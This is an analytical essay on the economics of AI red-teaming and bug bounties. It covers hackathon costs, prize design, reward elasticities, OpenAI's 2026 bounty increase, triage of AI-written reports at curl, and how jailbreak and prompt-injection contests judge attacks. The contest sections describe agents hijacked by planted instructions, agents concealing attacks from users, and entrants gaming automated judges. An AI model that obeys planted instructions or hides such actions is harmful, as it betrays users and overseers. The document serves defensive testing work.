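Hackathons are the cheapest part of Apart's programme. In November 2025, Apart estimated that a new hackathon for more than 300 people would cost about $12,500, or at most $42 per participant. A place in the Studio cost about $1,000, and a fellowship about $5,000.

Open Philanthropy provides the best outside check on these costs. It recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four of Apart's hackathons, an average of about $32,500 per hackathon. That is more than two and a half times Apart's later estimate, though the grants may have covered staff or start-up costs that the estimate leaves out.

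Apart has struggled to pay for its staff. In the spring of 2025 it warned that its money would run out in June, although it had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months. It asked for $954,800 to cover the next year, 73% of it to pay eight full-time staff. Apart survived, but by November it had only about four full-time staff and could not support all the qualified people who applied.

Public testing events therefore seem much better at recruiting people than at sustaining their work. Apart partly accepts this, describing its programme as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit". Its hackathons should be good value for a funder who wants more people to try safety research, but a funder who wants a test maintained for a year would need to pay somebody to do it after the hackathon ends.

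The Bogotá site was part of a later Apart hackathon with 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an account by the local organiser, reports that 179 people applied and 33 came on the first day. The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, and Apart paid $3,030 of it. The total covered food, a rented house and travel, but not central costs such as prizes and judging.

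Most of the Bogotá participants who submitted reports had never done AI safety research, but four of their 11 projects ranked in the top tenth of the 216 that Apart scored worldwide. Chance alone would have put about one there. Six speakers stayed to advise teams at the site, which may have helped. New Delhi produced 21 projects, none of them in the top tenth, so not every site can be expected to do as well as Bogotá.

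The organiser, a political scientist with a full-time job, prepared the event in six weeks without pay. Participants wanted to continue afterwards, and there were reunions, individual meetings and talks about starting a research group. But the organiser wrote that a part-time volunteer could not support them for long, and that time had been a tighter limit than talent or money. The organiser ended the account by appealing for funding to do the job full-time, and so had a reason to stress this point, but Apart's shortage of staff makes it easy to believe.

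## Setting the size and division of rewards

Testing has a cost even when nobody pays for it, because testers could have spent the hours on paid work or rest. A sponsor deciding how much to offer can therefore start from the tester's own decision. Taking part makes sense if

p × R + v ≥ c × h

where p is the chance of payment, R is the reward, v is the value of everything else the tester gains (such as enjoyment, practice or reputation), c is the value of an hour of their time, and h is the number of hours.

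Suppose someone values their time at $30 an hour and expects to spend 20 hours, or $600 worth of time, attacking the imaginary homework tutor. If they have a 5% chance of success and get no other benefit, they would need a reward of at least $12,000. If they would have given $400 worth of that time for fun, $4,000 would be enough.

In Anthropic's first classifier test, 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, and nobody won the top reward of $15,000. One such reward would have come to $3.18 per hour of the group's time, or $4.63 using the researchers' lowest estimate of the hours.

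The average participant spent about 26 hours, worth $770 at $30 an hour. The top reward alone would justify that time only if they had about a 5% chance of winning it. If all 183 participants had actually had that chance, about nine would have won.

This suggests, but does not prove, that many participants had reasons other than money. Some may have overestimated their chances, which would look the same in the data as enjoying the work. Others may have valued their time at much less than $30 an hour, or hoped that a good showing would lead to paid work. The test also provides little evidence about people who found the reward too small, because 222 of the 405 people Anthropic invited never became active participants.

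Nobody could have known p at the start, since the defence was new. Testers could stop at any time, so they only had to judge whether another hour was worthwhile. At $30 an hour and a $15,000 reward, each extra hour had to raise the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. After Anthropic published the result, later testers had good reason to expect worse odds. A sponsor in that position may need to raise R to keep the same people interested.

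### How contests divide effort

In a prize contest, a tester's chance of payment also depends on everyone else's work. A standard model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, assumes that each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, with time counted as spending. An entrant who spends x while the others spend X between them can expect to gain

R × x/(x + X) − x

It is worth spending more until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize, which happens when R × X/(x + X)² = 1. If all n entrants are alike, X is (n − 1)x, and each spends (n − 1)R/n². Together they spend (n − 1)R/n, which is always less than the prize. For a prize of $10,000, the results are:

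| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Average profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $1 |

Going from ten entrants to 100 raises total effort by only 10%, so each entrant does much less. At $30 an hour, $99 pays for about three hours of work, which is enough to find easy failures but rarely a difficult one.

Real testers often put in more time than the single-prize contest model allows. Even at $10 an hour, the time spent on Anthropic's test was worth $47,200, over three times the top reward. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's bounty could have paid more than one winner, but the gap is large. Enjoyment may explain part of it. If enjoyment offsets half the cost of an hour, the same prize attracts twice as many hours.

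Entrants put in less effort when their skills are unequal. If one of two entrants is an expert whose hours are twice as productive, each spends $2,222 instead of $2,500, and the expert wins two times in three. If the expert is ten times as productive, each spends only about $830, because the weaker entrant is unlikely to win and the expert doesn't need to spend much to stay ahead. Separate prizes for newcomers, like those Gray Swan offered in 2025, let weaker entrants compete against people they can beat.

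Several prizes can work better than a single large one. In 2001 the economists Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela analysed contests between people who know their own ability but not their rivals'. They showed that one prize produces the most total effort on average if each extra hour of work is as hard for an entrant as the last. If each extra hour is harder than the last, several prizes can produce more. Testers with full-time jobs are probably closer to the second case, because each extra hour is harder for them to spare.

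An organiser can also divide the pool in proportion to results, as Gray Swan did with part of its money. In Tullock's model, an entrant's share of the pool then equals their chance of winning a single prize. People who care only about average earnings would therefore work equally hard under either rule, while those who dislike risk would prefer the share.

The best number of entrants depends on how predictable the task is. A 2011 study of 9,661 software contests by Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani found that more rivals made each contestant try less hard, but also made an exceptional solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more for straightforward problems, and the chance of an exceptional solution mattered more for uncertain ones. A large open contest therefore suits a search for an unknown jailbreak, which is highly uncertain, but a sponsor would do better to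 pay a few people for predictable work such as checking 500 exam answers.

### What larger rewards buy

Economists measure how strongly people respond to pay with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in what they supply divided by the percentage change in pay. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated a median elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for bounty programmes on HackerOne. At that elasticity, a company that raised its rewards by 10% would get only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They used more than 3,800 observations from August 2014 to January 2020 and tried to separate the effect of rewards from other influences on the number of reports.

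Sridhar and Ng concluded that hackers are largely motivated by things other than money and that companies with little to spend can still benefit from a bounty. Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes to such companies. The estimate may well be right, but it could also be explained by hackers having already found most of the easy bugs and being unable to find many more at any modest price. The study also did not measure how serious each bug was, so a company that received the same number of reports but far more important ones would seem to have gained nothing.

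Google's experience suggests this omission matters. In July 2024 it raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the bugs outsiders reported in the six months after the increase with those they reported between January 2023 and the increase. In the table, "high merit" is a label Google's reviewers give to exceptional reports.

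| Type of bug | Bugs a month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but the number of exceptional reports tripled. Bugs in the most sensitive services increased even more. Google had received roughly one every three months before the change, and afterward it received three more a month. Wang and colleagues put the elasticity for these bugs at 7.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The interval is wide because there were few such bugs to begin with, so a sponsor should not expect a sevenfold response to its own increase.

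Wang and colleagues, who all had posts at Google Research, also looked at two other Google bounties, for abuse of its services and for open-source software, whose rewards had stayed about the same since 2022. Neither had a significant increase in any type of bug, which makes it less likely that hackers everywhere had simply become more productive. They still warn against attributing the whole change to money. They found statistical evidence of a sudden jump in July for the most sensitive services, but not for bugs as a whole.

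The larger rewards seem to have attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers, though the number of newcomers each month did not rise noticeably. Hackers who already looked for bugs in Google's products also found more of the most valuable ones. Wang and colleagues suggest considering two groups: professionals, who go where rewards are highest, and people who find a bug by chance and need only enough payment to make reporting it worthwhile. AI developers could use more professionals, since experts outside Anthropic's bounty found universal jailbreaks in a system that had withstood every bounty participant.

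The averages imply that Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. Some of this money must have gone to people who would have reported the same bug for less. The increase could still be worth the money if one of the extra bugs would have let a criminal into millions of accounts.

Higher rewards also have to offset the decline in bug discoveries after a programme's launch. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries peaked within weeks, then fell in proportion to the time since launch raised to the power −0.4. By that formula, a programme would receive about 40% as many bugs in its tenth month as in its first.

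Maillart and colleagues found that individual hackers stopped finding bugs in a programme before all its bugs had been found. The total reward for finding k bugs in one programme rose roughly as k to the power 1.40, but the frequency with which anyone found that many fell as k to the power −1.85. Their product, the expected payoff, falls as k increases, so a hacker does better to move to another programme than to keep searching the same one. The programme therefore needs new people to find the remaining bugs. When the number of participants doubled, the number of bugs found slightly more than doubled.

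Maillart and colleagues also found that new programmes drew reports away from existing ones. Sridhar and Ng found no evidence of this, and objected that the causation might run the other way, since companies may launch programmes when they see others getting plenty of reports. Sridhar's earlier Stanford thesis, *Hacking for Good*, had agreed with Maillart and colleagues about competition, but its estimate of hackers' response to price was the same as in Sridhar and Ng's later article. The price result therefore seems more reliable than the competition result.

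AI bounties may decline more slowly, because developers keep changing the models. A new model or classifier gives experienced testers a new target, much as a new programme does. Maillart and colleagues recommend publicising major updates and temporarily raising rewards for them, an approach that should suit AI companies.

### Who gets the money

Sponsors also have to decide how to pay when several testers succeed. If ten people attack the homework tutor and each has a 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, paying only the first finder lowers each person's chance of payment from 20% to about 9%. The sponsor would then have to offer more than twice as much to give testers the same expected earnings as paying every finder would.

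The two rules would then cost the same on average, but the sponsor that pays every finder would typically receive two jailbreaks instead of one. Paying for every novel finding is therefore usually better when the sponsor can tell new techniques from reworded ones. If it cannot, it may pay several times for the same discovery.

Most software bounties pay for every new bug, but only for the first report of each. Sridhar and Ng point out that the longer a company takes to fix a bug, the more likely it is that someone else will find it and earn nothing. This is a worse problem for jailbreaks, which can take much longer to fix. A small payment for independent duplicates would partly compensate the later finders. Duplicates are also useful to the sponsor, because ten separate reports of one weakness suggest that it is easy to find and should be fixed first.

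Partial awards raise a tester's chance of earning something. For example, a 2% chance of $50,000 is worth $1,000 on average, and a 10% chance of $5,000 for a near miss adds another $500. A tester can count on that money only if the sponsor has promised it. NDTV reported that OpenAI "may" pay smaller amounts for useful findings that fall short of a universal biology jailbreak. A published scale like Anthropic's would probably attract more effort for the same money, because testers who doubt that OpenAI will pay will give little weight to a possible award.

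Rewards can also rise until somebody claims them. Maillart and colleagues describe such a scheme, which Andy Ozment proposed for software. The reward starts low and grows at a steady rate, and only the first person to report a given bug collects it. The sponsor avoids overpaying for easy bugs and also learns from a lack of reports, because an unclaimed reward that has reached $20,000 is better evidence of a difficult target than one that has stayed at $500.

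If a reward rises until someone claims it, a person who has found a flaw may delay reporting it. When the reward is $5,000 and rises by $100 a day, waiting another day pays on average if the chance that a rival will claim it that day is below about 2%. At $20,000 the threshold is only 0.5%, so waiting becomes less attractive as the reward grows. A few days' delay may be acceptable for a flaw that lets students get a tutoring model to write their essays, but not for a jailbreak that gives useful help with a biological weapon. A developer could reduce the incentive to wait by raising the reward at irregular intervals, without announcing the dates.

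### OpenAI's increase of November 2026

OpenAI used several of these ideas when it raised its security bounties in November 2026. It had already raised its maximum reward for exceptional flaws from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The new maximum is $172,000, but the base reward for such a flaw is still at most $100,000, and bonuses account for the rest.

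Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how the bonuses work. OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature, by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, and by a further amount for loyalty. The example total of $171,925 implies that the highest loyalty level is also worth 15%:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The increase was greater for less extraordinary flaws. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward would rise almost eightfold, from $6,500 to $51,577. Applying the same three bonuses to a base of $30,000 gives exactly this figure, so even a newcomer with no bonuses would receive over four times the old amount. Pogorelec reported that the midpoints of the ranges for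 medium, high and critical flaws had also more than quadrupled on average.

These examples show what OpenAI could pay. According to Punto Informatico, researchers at Parameter Labs had earlier received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. A tester who looks only at the maximum will overestimate R and may be angry when the payment arrives.

The largest bonus is for recent features, which testers have had the least time to examine. OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for newly launched features. This fits Maillart and colleagues' advice well. The quality bonus should also help, because reliable demonstrations of flaws save OpenAI's engineers time.

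The loyalty bonus is harder to assess. Google's experience suggests that established hackers find more valuable bugs when pay rises, and someone who could lose a high loyalty level has another reason to follow the rules. But Maillart and colleagues advise programmes to recruit new people instead of working harder to keep those who have done well. For the same exceptional finding, a newcomer would receive $149,500, which is $22,425 less than a top-level regular would get. That difference probably won't discourage many newcomers, but it doesn't help to attract them.

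Google's results give OpenAI reason to expect better reports, but not necessarily many more. To show whether its increase worked, OpenAI would need to publish figures on serious flaws and the number of people who found them, because the largest payment alone would be very little evidence.

### Credit, sale and misuse

A tester who finds a flaw can often publish it instead of claiming a bounty. The early ChatGPT jailbreakers published theirs for attention and fun. A bounty that requires silence takes away that benefit, so the reward has to be higher to make up for it. Sponsors could reduce this loss by crediting testers publicly without revealing the technique.

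Testers can also sell some flaws to exploit brokers, who resell undisclosed software flaws, often for use in surveillance or attacks. Wang and colleagues write that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties pay, but want a much narrower range of flaws. A company cannot expect to outbid brokers every time, but it has some advantage with honest testers, who would accept less for a legal payment that does not help anyone attack the public.

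The temptation to sell a flaw depends on what a criminal could do with it. Sridhar and Ng cite Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who suggested that hackers choose bounties partly based on what the black market would pay. Stolen social media logins have little value there, while a flaw in a bank's systems can lead directly to money. Sridhar and Ng found fewer valid reports for financial companies, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and banks may have fewer bugs.

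A bounty that pays quickly and reliably can compete with a higher offer. Maillart and colleagues recommend making bounties quick and easy to claim, much as Apple drew people away from pirated music with cheap, convenient downloads. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, about a model it worked on with researchers from MIT and Harvard, likewise concludes that price alone does not control the market for undisclosed flaws. HackerOne argues that paying for tools that help people find flaws depletes attackers' stock of them more efficiently than paying for flaws one at a time. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so a conclusion that favored them would have suited it better.

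These comparisons apply imperfectly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that produces rude poems has little resale value, while one that helps with weapons could be valuable to a very small number of dangerous people. A $50,000 bounty will not persuade someone who wants a weapon to give up the plan, but it can pay an honest tester to find the same weakness first, so that the developer can fix it.

High rewards could also encourage testers to hoard their findings. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak while the reward is $25,000 and expects the reward to double. Waiting would earn more on average if the technique has more than a 50% chance of still working and being unclaimed when the increase comes. Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly raised their top rewards, so testers could reasonably expect further increases. But the companies also update their models often, and a jailbreak that works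 today may be worthless next month. This makes hoarding riskier than it would be for a flaw in software that rarely changes.

OpenAI's rules for the November increase reduce the advantage of waiting to report. OpenAI said it would apply the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and would make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. A tester who reported early therefore lost nothing, unless OpenAI had paid the reward more than 30 days before. Promising to do this for every future increase would be a cheap way to discourage testers from holding back reports.

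Google's figures are consistent with hoarding but don't prove it. Reports of bugs in its most sensitive services became more common as soon as the rewards went up, although Wang and colleagues note that such bugs can take months to find. Some hackers may have already found bugs and either held them back or decided they weren't worth writing up. Either would make the immediate response to an increase look larger than the lasting one. Reports of these bugs did become less common later in 2025, but that would also happen if hackers had found most of the bugs within their reach.

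Larger rewards also make leaks more tempting, since an employee who knows of an unfixed flaw could pass it to a friend and share the reward. Half of $50,000 is little compared with a well-paid job at an AI company, but a contractor who grades submissions may earn far less and see many working attacks. A developer can limit this risk by restricting who sees submissions and recording each flaw its own staff find, so that nobody can sell it back to the company as new.

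## Judging submissions and handling their volume

Before a sponsor pays for a finding, someone has to decide whether it is real. Security teams sort reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope and worthless, a process they call *triage*. AI developers have published little about their triage, but there is a better public record for curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, described curl's triage in a series of posts that led up to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

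curl opened its bounty in April 2019 and received 477 reports in the first five and a half years. Of these, 73 (15%) described security flaws and 92 (19%) described ordinary bugs. Another 311 (65%) described neither. The team typically took 36 hours to conclude that a report concerned a real security problem.

### From report to payment

Triage starts with checking whether a report is in scope. curl's bounty covered the software but not the project's website, so the team could reject complaints about the website at once. OpenAI runs one bounty for security and another for safety, and its staff may move a report between them. Scope is harder to define for AI because a hijacked agent that leaks a user's files is both a security problem and a safety problem.

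A reviewer then tries to reproduce the flaw. For a bug in curl, a developer can build the affected version and run the reporter's script. To check a jailbreak, a reviewer needs the same model version, settings and preceding conversation, and may still get a different answer. If the company has updated the model since the report, a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the tester was wrong.

Severity ratings cause arguments because they determine how much a reporter is paid. curl's reporters received roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Stenberg wrote that reporters usually rated their findings several degrees higher than the team did, and that the team sometimes imposed its own rating. Only three of the 73 confirmed flaws were of high severity. Ratings are even more debatable for an AI agent, since the harm depends on what each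 customer has connected it to. An agent that obeys a stranger's email may do far more damage at a bank than at a flower shop.

Software teams judge novelty by treating two reports as the same flaw if one fix resolves both. This test works badly for jailbreaks because retraining a model may stop several unrelated attacks, or stop one wording of an attack but not another.

Some software bounty programmes pay only after a flaw is fixed. The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that paid for reports of flaws in curl and other open-source projects, required the project to fix the flaw and publish a notice first, according to HackerOne (2026), which runs it. An AI developer that copied this rule could keep a tester waiting until it trained its next model. It would do better to pay once it has verified the attack.

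A tester who disagrees with a rejection can usually appeal only to the people who made it. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation when a team closes a report as "not applicable", so some people who reported bugs to curl argued for the label "informative", which carries no penalty. An outside referee would be fairer, but a developer can hardly show a stranger a working jailbreak for biological weapons. Staff of government AI institutes could plausibly serve as referees, since they heard appeals in Gray Swan's 2025 contest.

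### Proving that an attack works half the time

OpenAI's rule that an agent hijacking must be reproducible at least 50% of the time omits an important detail, the number of trials.

Suppose an attack works in eight trials out of ten. If its true success rate were 50%, it would still work eight or more times in 5.5% of ten-trial tests. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, so eight successes are not enough to show that the true rate is above 50%. Nine would be enough, because an attack with a 50% success rate would work nine or more times in only 1.1% of tests.

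But a company that insisted on nine out of ten would reject most attacks that actually meet its rule. The table compares that standard with requiring only five.

| True success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 | Chance of at least 9 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 62% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 83% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 99% | 38% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 74% |

More trials help both sides. With 100 trials, 59 successes are enough to reject a true success rate of 50% or less, and an attack that works 60% of the time has about a 62% chance of succeeding at least 59 times.

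The company should also run the trials itself. If an attack works half the time and a tester runs 20 batches of ten trials, there is a 19% chance that at least one batch will have nine or more successes. If the tester submits only that batch, the attack will look much more reliable than it is.

OpenAI has given no reason for choosing 50%, beyond wanting attacks that work "reliably". A likely reason is that rarer failures take more tries to reproduce and to confirm as fixed. An engineer would need 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. After a repair, the engineer would need another 299 tries without a failure to be similarly confident that the rate had fallen below 1%.

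But if an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* adds that one successful exploit can compromise a whole system. An attacker who planted the same instruction where 10,000 agents would read it could expect to hijack about 100 of them. This is a good argument for the much lower standard proposed in the 2026 forum post on safety bounties.

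The 63% figure assumes that the tries are independent. If an agent fails only when its user phrases a request in one unusual way, repeating the attack on a user who phrases it normally achieves nothing. Even so, the critics are right about the danger, and OpenAI's difficulty is mostly labour, which testers could take on. A script and a complete log showing 20 successes in 1,000 runs would put the true rate between about 1.2% and 3.1%, and OpenAI could rerun the script overnight. OpenAI could accept such evidence for attacks that do serious harm, such as leaking medical records, and keep the 50% rule for the rest.

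### How contests judge attacks

Gray Swan's 2025 contest received about 60,000 attempts a day, so human experts ruled only on appeals against the automated judge's decisions. Entrants have no reason to report an attempt wrongly counted as a success, so appeals correct only wrongful rejections and tend to raise the number of successes.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held later that year, used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A language model then scored the agent's reply to its user from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid the attack. An attack passed if every score exceeded 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the model.

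The second judge had a large effect on the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply satisfied the model judge in only about half of those cases, so its published rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate was 0.5%, and its replies passed about 24% of the time, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by the published rates, but only about eight times as vulnerable by harmful actions alone. The count of harmful actions matters to users such as banks, which will care if an agent sends money to a thief whether or not the agent mentions it.

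A program that compares an agent's actions with a fixed pattern produces few false positives, but it can miss harm done in an unexpected way. A score given by a model is less certain. Dziemian and colleagues based the threshold of 7 on experience from earlier contests and did not tune it on the Arena's data.

Judging errors matter most for the strongest models, because few submissions against them succeed. A judge might recognise 95% of successful submissions and wrongly pass 3% of unsuccessful ones. If 100 of 1,000 submissions against a weak model truly succeeded, this judge would pass 95 real successes and 27 false ones. If only ten of 1,000 truly succeeded against a strong model, it would pass nine or ten real successes and about 30 false ones, so most of the recorded successes would be judging errors.

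Entrants can also learn what a judge wrongly accepts, especially if they get a verdict within seconds and can try again. The Arena reduced this risk by hiding the attacker's text from the model judge, so entrants could not address it directly. They could still influence it through the agent's reply, which the judge had to read. The safest check is to have a person reread a random sample of successes before the sponsor pays the largest prizes.

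Near-duplicates are hard to count because the result depends on how organisers group similar attacks. To remove exact copies, the Arena's organisers gave each attack a digital fingerprint, but changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. To find reworded copies, they converted each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and linked attacks whose lists had a similarity above 0.8. The researchers on the earlier contest used 0.9. A lower threshold merges more attacks into each group. Two attacks with little in common can also end up in the same group if both resemble a third.

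The Arena's largest family of attacks counts as 63 successes under the fingerprint method and as one under the similarity method. Neither figure is the right basis for payment. A sponsor could pay in full for the first attack in a group and a small amount for each further model or scenario it breaks, because knowing how widely an attack works is also useful.

### The flood of AI-written reports

In 2024 Stenberg wrote that the curl team dismissed most bad reports within minutes, but that long, plausible ones caused more trouble because somebody had to investigate them before rejecting them. Language models then made such reports easy to write. By July 2025 about a fifth of curl's submissions were what he called "AI slop", and only about 5% of that year's submissions had proved to be real vulnerabilities.

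Three or four of curl's seven security volunteers and staff spent perhaps half an hour each on every report, and sometimes as long as three hours. Even at the low end, that is 1.5 hours of work per report, so the team spends 10 hours for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 30 hours when 5% are.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg blamed the AI-written junk, a decline in reports from humans, and reporters who would rather exaggerate a flaw than help fix it. He suspected that money was a large part of the cause. But HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year, so money can't be the whole explanation.

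Later events complicate his explanation further. Reports fell sharply in February, when curl was also using a different reporting system. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI, yet 15% to 16% identified real vulnerabilities, as high a share as before the flood. Better AI tools probably explain most of this improvement, since removing a reward is unlikely to attract more skilled reporters.

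Programmes that pay for reports may have fared worse that spring. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or poor. This fits Stenberg's suspicion about money, although Bugcrowd's clients differ from curl in many other ways.

Good reports can overwhelm a team too. Unlike a false report, which ends with a rejection, a real one requires a patch and a public notice. By the time Stenberg wrote *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one report a day and had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities about halfway through a release cycle, and he was spending almost all his days on this work.

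HackerOne also cited too many good findings when it paused the Internet Bug Bounty to new submissions on 27 March 2026. It said that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between discovering flaws and repairing them. It continued to process claims already submitted. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Its split of 80% to the finder and 20% to the project made sense when flaws were hard to find. Node.js had seen no great rise in reports over the year before curl's decision, but the pause forced it to stop its own rewards, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

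Google's March change to its open-source bounty was narrower than a ban on AI-generated submissions. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported such a ban, but the Google statement it quotes is about requiring "higher-quality proof", which an AI-assisted reporter could supply. Google was concerned about reports that invented ways to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security.

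### Which remedies work

Stenberg tried several simple remedies before he ended curl's bounty. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he said in a talk that he had asked people to declare whether they used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day, though public shaming worked a little.

A deposit, refunded for valid reports, would hit careless reporters hardest. If a report has a chance p of being valid, the reward is R and the deposit is D, submitting it pays on average only when

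p × R > (1 − p) × D

With a $26 deposit, someone who is right 1% of the time and hopes for $2,500 would lose money on average. A tester who is right half the time would forfeit an average of $13 per report and earn $1,250. But a deposit deters only people who know their odds, and Stenberg thought many of curl's worst reporters sincerely believed they were helping. He rejected the idea because international payments and refunds are a lot of work and because a fee would shut out some people with real findings. In AI bounties, an honest tester could also lose the deposit through an unlucky set of trials.

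Reputation limits are easier to run. Node.js introduced a requirement based on Signal, HackerOne's measure of how good a person's past reports were. Such a rule excludes newcomers along with spammers, which is a serious drawback for AI developers who want testers with unusual backgrounds. Limiting each new account to one open report would hurt newcomers less, since someone with one excellent finding needs to send only one report. Stenberg has asked for controls of this kind, including limits based on account age.

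Requiring proof is the most promising remedy, because a machine can check the proof. curl had little trouble with AI-written code contributions because about 200 automated jobs test each one before a person spends time on it. Google has applied the same principle to Chrome. SecurityWeek reported that the company now wants concise reports with a working demonstration of the bug and little else. According to the announcement in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, AI has made it much easier to explain a bug's cause and suggest a fix once someone has a test case. A well-written explanation is therefore no longer much evidence of careful work.

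An AI developer can ask for the equivalent: the exact inputs, the model version and a script that repeats the attack. Unlike curl, it also has records of the conversation on its own servers, so it can check the tester's transcript against them and reject an invented one in seconds. This does not work for open-weight models that testers run on their own hardware, where the developer has to repeat the attack itself.

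Machine triage can shorten the queue but will discard some good reports. If five of 100 reports are real, a filter that keeps 95% of the real ones and removes 90% of the others would leave staff about 14 to read, but would lose one real finding in every 20. Staff could detect such losses by reading a random sample of the rejected reports. HackerOne offers open-source projects free AI-assisted triage, and its product manager Michiel Prins told Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) that the aim is to "filter noise early". HackerOne sells the same service to companies, so independent figures on what its filter discards would be more useful than its assurances.

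Filtering out bad reports doesn't help a team that has more real flaws than it can repair. Google is also trying to automate repairs, with an agent called CodeMender that diagnoses a flaw, writes a patch and tests it, but it concedes that many AI-generated patches take maintainers more time to review than they save. AI developers have no such tool for jailbreaks, and fixing one may require retraining the model, so a large number of valid reports could be even harder for them to handle.

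### What human testers can still add

Automated attackers now rival contest entrants at the contests' own tasks, as OpenAI's GPT-Red did on a replica of the Arena. AI models are also finding large numbers of software flaws. Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, reported Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model had helped researchers and partners find more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects within six weeks. Anthropic was still analysing them, and curl's experience is a reason to wait until maintainers confirm how many are real.

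curl also offers a rough comparison between an automated scan and people who use AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability in its first scan of curl. Outside reporters, nearly all of them using AI, later supplied most or all of the twelve that curl confirmed in half a release cycle. One scan is a small effort beside months of work by many people, some of whom may have used equally strong models. The comparison does suggest that it still matters who directs the tools and how many different people try.

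AI will probably eventually be able to find every kind of software bug that human testers can. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath Stenberg's April post, Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every bug that AI had found in Firefox. AI may soon be able to find every bug that such a researcher could. When testing AI models, people keep a clearer advantage in deciding what should count as a failure. GPT-Red needed scenarios in which somebody had already defined the harmful action. Twitter's users noticed without any such definition that its cropping tool seemed to treat faces differently by race.

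People also have to check the automated judges. If an automated attacker makes a million attempts against a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will get about 1,000 false successes, and if it learns from its successes, it will produce more of them. Experts who reread a sample can find the error and correct the judge. A sponsor should pay for that work by the hour.

Developers can save human testers' time by using their own automated attackers first. Stenberg similarly advises anyone opening a software bounty to run every available tool, fix what it finds, and only then invite the public. An AI developer that did so would also have a dated list of known attacks to help it recognise duplicates. It would have to offer higher rewards, because the remaining flaws would be harder to find. Rewards are already falling for bugs that machines find easily. Google cut Chrome's base reward for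 memory errors to $500, and some of its rewards are now a tenth of what they were.

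## Access, legal protection and the right to publish

A developer can run a million attacks on its own model overnight without asking anyone, but an outside tester needs permission, an account that the developer won't close because of the testing, enough queries to get a reliable answer, and somewhere to send the findings. Some work also requires a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

A tester needs about 300 tries to reliably catch a failure that occurs 1% of the time. Checking the imaginary homework tutor on 100 kinds of request would therefore take about 30,000 messages, which would cost $600 at two cents each. Many services also have rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can make in a given period.

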